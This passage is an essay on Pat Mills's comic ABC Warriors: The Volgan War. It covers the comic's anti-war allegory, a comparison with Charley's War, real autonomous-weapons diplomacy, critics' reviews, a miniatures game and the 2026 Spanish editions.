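*Charley's War* is the best evidence for the objection. Mills and the artist Joe Colquhoun started it in 1979, the year *ABC Warriors* began. Charley Bourne joins the army at 16. Publishers Weekly's *Charley's War* describes him as a devout believer in king and country, and his officers as mostly "sadistic martinets or doddering fools". Hammerstein was built with the same patriotism, and Rodney resembles those officers. When the strip ended in 1985, Charley was "disillusioned and on the dole", according to the University of Liverpool's *Charley's War author challenges Great War revisionists* (2014). Steelhorn is also denied what he was promised, but more violently, when he is put in the furnace.

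Mills has made similar points about human soldiers. In *Pat Mills*, an interview from the 2000s, he told Emery that an "odious class system" had sacrificed soldiers like Charley. He believed that wars could enrich the winning side, and asked why young working-class men should die for "rich vested interests". According to Warlord Games's summary of *The Volgan War*, the United States claims to be liberating people but is actually after oil. Mills also told Emery about a soldier who had joined up because of war comics. This made Mills uncomfortable because he had co-created a war comic himself, and *Charley's War* was partly an attempt to stop comics recruiting "cannon fodder".

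Zippo's names and orders refer to a different war, the one in Vietnam. American soldiers there engraved mottoes on their Zippo lighters and used the lighters to burn villages. His other name, Agent Orange, comes from the herbicide that American aircraft sprayed there. His secret orders at Zarnhem come from the "Phoenix program", which was also the name of a real campaign to capture or kill the Viet Cong's civilian organisers.

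Earles (2014), introducing another interview with Mills, describes *ABC Warriors* as "the anti-war message of *Charley's War* with robots". The interviewer's description seems basically right. If so, the stories are poor evidence about whether real machines could suffer, since Mills assumes that his robots do because soldiers do.

Still, the allegory doesn't explain everything, because no army could build a human soldier who was unable to attack the owner of an arms company, or reset a human pacifist to a default personality. Nobody designed Charley's mind, so he can come to doubt his officers, but Hammerstein has to do so with a mind designed to trust them. These parts of the stories are about what an owner may do to a mind he has made. They would raise a moral problem for any machine that really could suffer, though Mills doesn't help readers work out which machines could.

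### Real remote and autonomous weapons

Simpler versions of some of these weapons exist. Crews have flown armed drones from bases thousands of miles away since the early 2000s, and like the officers in the bunkers, they see the fighting without sharing the physical danger. The Slings and Arrows calls Joe's satellite-guided bullet a believable extension of real technology, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, test-fired a bullet that steers itself in flight in 2014 and 2015. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) defines the autonomous weapons that diplomats are debating as weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Remotely flown drones and guided bullets don't fit this definition. In the comic, Joe chooses his own target and the generals steer most of the Hammersteins, but Hammerstein himself and the paratroopers would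 fit it. The distinction is getting harder to maintain in practice, because jamming can cut a drone's link to its operator, which gives armies a reason to let the drone finish the attack alone.

The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 2023 mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), left open whether an agreement would be binding. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported negotiating on the basis of the group's text. The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a Red Cross statement issued on 18 November, urged states to preserve "meaningful human control" over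 force. The conference extended the experts' drafting to 2028 but did not agree to start negotiating a new protocol. The experts are to recommend whether the rules should be legally binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

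## How readers and critics received it

Reviewers liked *The Volgan War*, and most of them liked Langley's art best. They had more complaints about Mills's writing, and two of them disagreed completely about whether the ending works.

The most detailed reviews come from comics sites and blogs. Grant Goggans, an American who writes the blogs Thrillpowered Thursday and The Hipster Dad's Bookshelf, reviewed the first volume twice on the latter, on 29 October 2009 and 24 March 2012. In *CR Holiday Interview #17*, Spurgeon (2010) talked to him about *2000 AD*, the weekly he had read since 1986. Goggans was a devoted fan, but he had not enjoyed Mills's work of the 1990s and said he wouldn't lose any sleep if *2000 AD* cancelled *Sláine*.

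Derek Künsken, a Canadian science-fiction novelist, knew nothing about the robots when he read an advance copy of *The Mek Files 04*, which collects the first two volumes. He reviewed it for Black Gate in *Reading 2000AD's The ABC Warriors for the First Time*, shortly before the book's release in March 2018. He disclosed that his own publisher, Solaris, has the same owner as *2000 AD*, and said that he gets nothing for reviewing its comics. He also said he wouldn't have written the review if he hadn't liked the book. That probably matters more than the shared owner, because it means he wouldn't have published a bad review.

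The Slings and Arrows, a graphic novel review site, covered each of the four volumes separately. Its review of the first volume, written about ten years later, looks back at the art. Keogh reviewed *The Mek Files 04* for the same site.

### Langley's art

Goggans admired several earlier artists on the strip, including Mike McMahon and Simon Bisley, but in his 2009 review, *The ABC Warriors*, he wrote that Langley had at last found the "definitive" look for the robots. He had been impressed by the battlefields full of rusting soldiers in the weekly, and thought they looked even better on the book's heavier paper. He put the volume on his short list for the best book of the year.

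The Slings and Arrows also makes a case for Langley as the best artist the series has had. He has drawn more pages of it than all the others put together. The site praises volume three most highly. Its reviewer places Langley in the tradition of *Métal Hurlant*, the French science-fiction magazine of the 1970s, and writes that nobody who wants painted robot warfare will find a finer graphic novel. Volume four has fewer of the enormous, crowded spreads, but the reviewer excuses this because nobody could keep up the work that went into volume three.

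The only real complaint about the art concerns the human characters, for whom Langley used photographs of actors. Künsken didn't think their faces were badly done, but they occasionally distracted him from the story by making him notice how different real faces are from the simplified expressions that cartoonists have used for a century. The robots' faces, which are mostly metal plates, didn't distract him.

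### Mills's writing

Mills wrote *ABC Warriors* in 1979 as a conventional weekly serial, with each episode resolving one cliffhanger and setting up the next. The Slings and Arrows credits him with planning much further ahead in *The Volgan War*. Zippo's appearances in the different memories turn out to be connected, and so do Blackblood's crimes. Steelhorn seems to do very little until volume four, but the reviewer was pleased to find that Mills had already slipped in everything a reader needs to understand his role in the finale.

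Other reviewers liked the structure too. Künsken compared it to *The Canterbury Tales* because the travellers take turns telling stories, and he enjoyed seeing Mongrol's history with Lara from three or four sides. Keogh noted that Mills varies the memories to suit each robot's personality and speciality. Goggans most liked the strange ideas, such as the giant Stalins and the taxi that comes apart into a weapon. He also thought the first volume was especially helpful to new readers, which the series had not always been.

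Switching between past and present works less well in volume two, according to The Slings and Arrows. The switches are less frequent and feel forced, and the story on Mars hardly advances. The reviewer adds that both problems are less obvious when the first two volumes are read together, so selling the story in such short pieces may be partly to blame.

No critic called Mills subtle, and Keogh didn't think he needed to be, but Keogh found "more polemic and less humour" than in earlier stories. He thought the few remaining jokes were good, especially one that depends on Blackblood not understanding a basic English term. The reviewer for The Slings and Arrows found the passages in volume three about a robot's taste in music gratuitous, but enjoyed the extra material Mills wrote to fill out that book, in which each Warrior answers an immigration questionnaire in character. The questions on real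 American visa forms had amazed Mills.

### The argument over the ending

Goggans returned to the series in 2012, when all four books were out, and called it a masterpiece and easily the best *ABC Warriors* story since *The Black Hole* in 1988. He thought it weakened in the third part, where some events puzzled him, but recovered for a "colossal, incredible finish".

The Slings and Arrows took almost the opposite view. Its reviewer thought volume three might be the peak of Mills's work on his favourite themes, but was disappointed by volume four, in which Mills builds up to an enormous battle and "delivers a skirmish".

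At the end, Volkhan and Blackblood have both escaped and the team has lost a member for good. The two reviewers seem to have wanted different things from an ending. Goggans liked being left with a broken team and dangerous new enemies. The other reviewer expected the villains to have "an enjoyable return" but wanted something more definitive after four volumes. The second view is stronger if *The Volgan War* is meant as a complete story, because its main villain is still at large on the last page, and weaker if the four books are one long episode of a series that Mills and Langley then continued for years.

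The Slings and Arrows and Goggans both found the books too thin. Volume four has just over sixty pages of story, and The Slings and Arrows would have preferred it bound together with volume three. Goggans liked the original hardbacks, but when Rebellion reissued the first two as paperbacks, he asked why it hadn't collected all four in a single 384-page book. Hachette's two later hardbacks total 384 pages.

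American readers had trouble getting hold of these comics. Goggans told Spurgeon that Diamond, which supplied American comic shops, had cancelled its orders for about half a dozen of Rebellion's paperbacks and never offered several others. His own shop was still missing seven issues of the weekly from the middle of 2009. He also blamed Rebellion for promoting its comics in America with no more than a "polite murmur". He hoped *2000 AD* would still be coming out in ten years, but thought it would probably never be a hit in America.

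### What reviewers made of the robots

Künsken paid the most attention to how humans treat the robots. He saw pathos and tragedy in Hammerstein having to deal with humans using robots, "even sentient robots", to fight their wars. He also thought the story took a new look at how humans and robots might judge each other. But he spent only about two sentences on this and attributed the rest to familiar elements of military science fiction, such as soldiers who doubt their officers and lose their friends.

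Mills writes dialogue in short bursts of wordplay that no real person would speak. The Slings and Arrows reviewer of volume two thinks this suits a cast of robots, because it sets them at a slight distance as "imitations of humanity", however well they are built and programmed. This fits awkwardly with the story, because if Hammerstein's grief for his platoon is only an imitation, the generals who treat robots as expendable have done much less wrong. But the remark is about style, and the reviewer may not have meant it as a judgement on whether the robots feel anything.

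Mills usually takes the side of freedom against control, and the same site's reviewer of volume three thought it might be interesting to see him argue the other side. Volkhan already complicates Mills's usual position in *The Volgan War*, because he is free of human control and uses his freedom to rule other robots. Künsken noticed that Volkhan uses his hammer and sickle on his own troops as often as on the enemy, but neither reviewer developed the point.

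None of these reviewers discusses artificial intelligence as such, or asks whether a machine could have a conscience or who would be responsible for its actions. The invention that worried them was a bullet with no mind of its own, which Joe steers with a taxi's satellite navigation. The Slings and Arrows calls it "a truly frightening prospect", and Keogh found it especially disturbing. The reviewers may have focused on it partly because most of the reviews date from years when a guided bullet was much easier to imagine than a robot one could talk to. They also saw the robots as old soldiers with strong personalities, which is mostly what Mills meant them to be.

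One of Künsken's readers liked that the series considers how intelligent machines would be practically immortal, and for that reason he forgave Mills the retcons, which he normally dislikes. Another warned that the robots' immortality makes the story confusing, because the plot jumps back and forth over the ages.

### The miniatures game

In November 2023 Warlord Games, a British maker of tabletop wargames, began taking orders for *ABC Warriors: The Miniatures Game*. The company based the game on the four volumes of *The Volgan War* and on *Fallout*, the 2017–18 story that the company treats as their epilogue. Andy Chambers and Gav Thorpe designed the game, according to brennon's *ABC Warriors! Warlord Taking Pre-Orders For New Starter Set* (2023).

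It is a skirmish game in which each player commands a handful of figures. The starter set gives one side Sergeant Hammerstein and three Mark I robots, and the other side Volkhan and three Volgan war droids called AK47s. The set also includes a resin Howard Quartz. Players can fight single missions or a campaign in which their robots develop from battle to battle. Further sets add Mongrol with a robo-paratrooper, Blackblood with two other Volgans, and flying robots called Yaks. All the figures are based on Langley's drawings.

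The first comments from players under brennon's article were mostly about whether to buy the game. One planned to buy everything and called Warlord's *2000 AD* system possibly the most fun he'd had with a skirmish game. Another loved the company's *Sláine* figures but complained that players rolled a lot of dice and not much happened. He wondered whether he would just paint the robots and put them away. Several wanted Warlord to adapt other *2000 AD* strips next, or to make figures based on Bisley's versions of the characters.

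The starter set is called *Increase the Peace*, after Hammerstein's slogan, which is an ironic name for a box of soldiers. Mills had been bothered that people could enjoy the fighting in war comics and miss the argument against it, and the set raises the same problem. Warlord at least keeps the argument in its background notes, which also suggest that the robots often show more humanity than the human characters. How much of this comes through during play presumably depends on the players.

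### Interest from film-makers

Mills told Williams in 2014 that he knew of well-known producers and directors who liked the ABC Warriors but "never actually sign on the dotted line". He thought Hollywood expected to get the same results by inventing similar robots, and gave *Pacific Rim*, Guillermo del Toro's 2013 film about giant fighting machines, as an example. He believed the Warriors had more "heart" than any of these substitutes, but that only regular readers would realise it. Mills is not a neutral judge, but the reviewers who admired the characters would probably agree with him.

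An ABC robot had already appeared in the 1995 film *Judge Dredd* as the villain's bodyguard. According to an essay on Professor Latinx, a University of Texas website, that film and the 2012 *Dredd* popularised the weekly among people who hadn't known that Judge Dredd came from a British comic.

The next *2000 AD* strip to become a film was *Rogue Trooper*, about a genetically engineered soldier. In *How Duncan Jones Battled Tech Hurdles and Indie Movie Budgets*, Taylor (2026) interviewed the director, who made it as an animated film on an independent film's budget. The same approach might suit *The Volgan War*, since most of its characters are robots and Langley already made his pictures on a computer. For now, Mills's complaint still seems to hold.

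### The Spanish editions of 2026

The Spanish publisher Dolmen Editorial announced the first volume of a complete *ABC Warriors* in chronological order in its *Catálogo de novedades Marzo 2026* (2026), during the run-up to the fiftieth anniversary of *2000 AD*. The catalogue lists a 280-page hardback priced at €34.90, with Mek-Quake renamed Mek-Moto and the Mess renamed Masa. The two volumes published in 2026 contain stories from before *The Volgan War*, which should follow if Dolmen carries out its plan.

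Juan Antonio Mejías reviewed the first volume, Cuantica Grafica's *ABC Warriors 1* (2026), on 10 July. It collects the 1979 stories and *The Black Hole*, so Spanish readers now have the account of the pacifist Mark II and the troubled upbringing of the Mark III. Mejías reads the book as a savage satire on human stupidity. Humans make war so terrible that soldiers can't fight it, so they build robots to fight instead. He writes that a sensible civilisation would have considered giving up war when the robots couldn't cope either, but the humans build more dangerous robots.

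Mejías thinks the big joke of the series is that the killing machines are much more reasonable than the people who built them. The robots have obsessions and homicidal tendencies but are honest about them, whereas the humans mostly turn up to show how incompetent they are. This is true of Hammerstein and most of the officers above him, but it is harder to accept of Blackblood, whom Mejías describes as a professional traitor and whose betrayals work only because he hides them.

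Mejías published his review of the second volume, Cuantica Grafica's *ABC Warriors 2* (2026), on 26 October. In its two stories, *Khronicles of Khaos* and *Hellbringer*, the Warriors take up Deadlock's anarchist religion and have to collect seven human heads for it. Mejías is amused that Deadlock fights power by founding a doctrine and persuading a group of war machines to follow him.

More seriously, the reviewer argues that the robots want to escape the logic of war but still solve their problems as warriors, fighting systems of domination with abilities those systems gave them. He compares this to giving up an addiction when the manufacturer has installed the drug. The comparison fits *The Volgan War* at least as well as the stories he was reviewing, since Steelhorn, who had wanted to be a fireman, saves Marineris City with the weapon he carried in the war.
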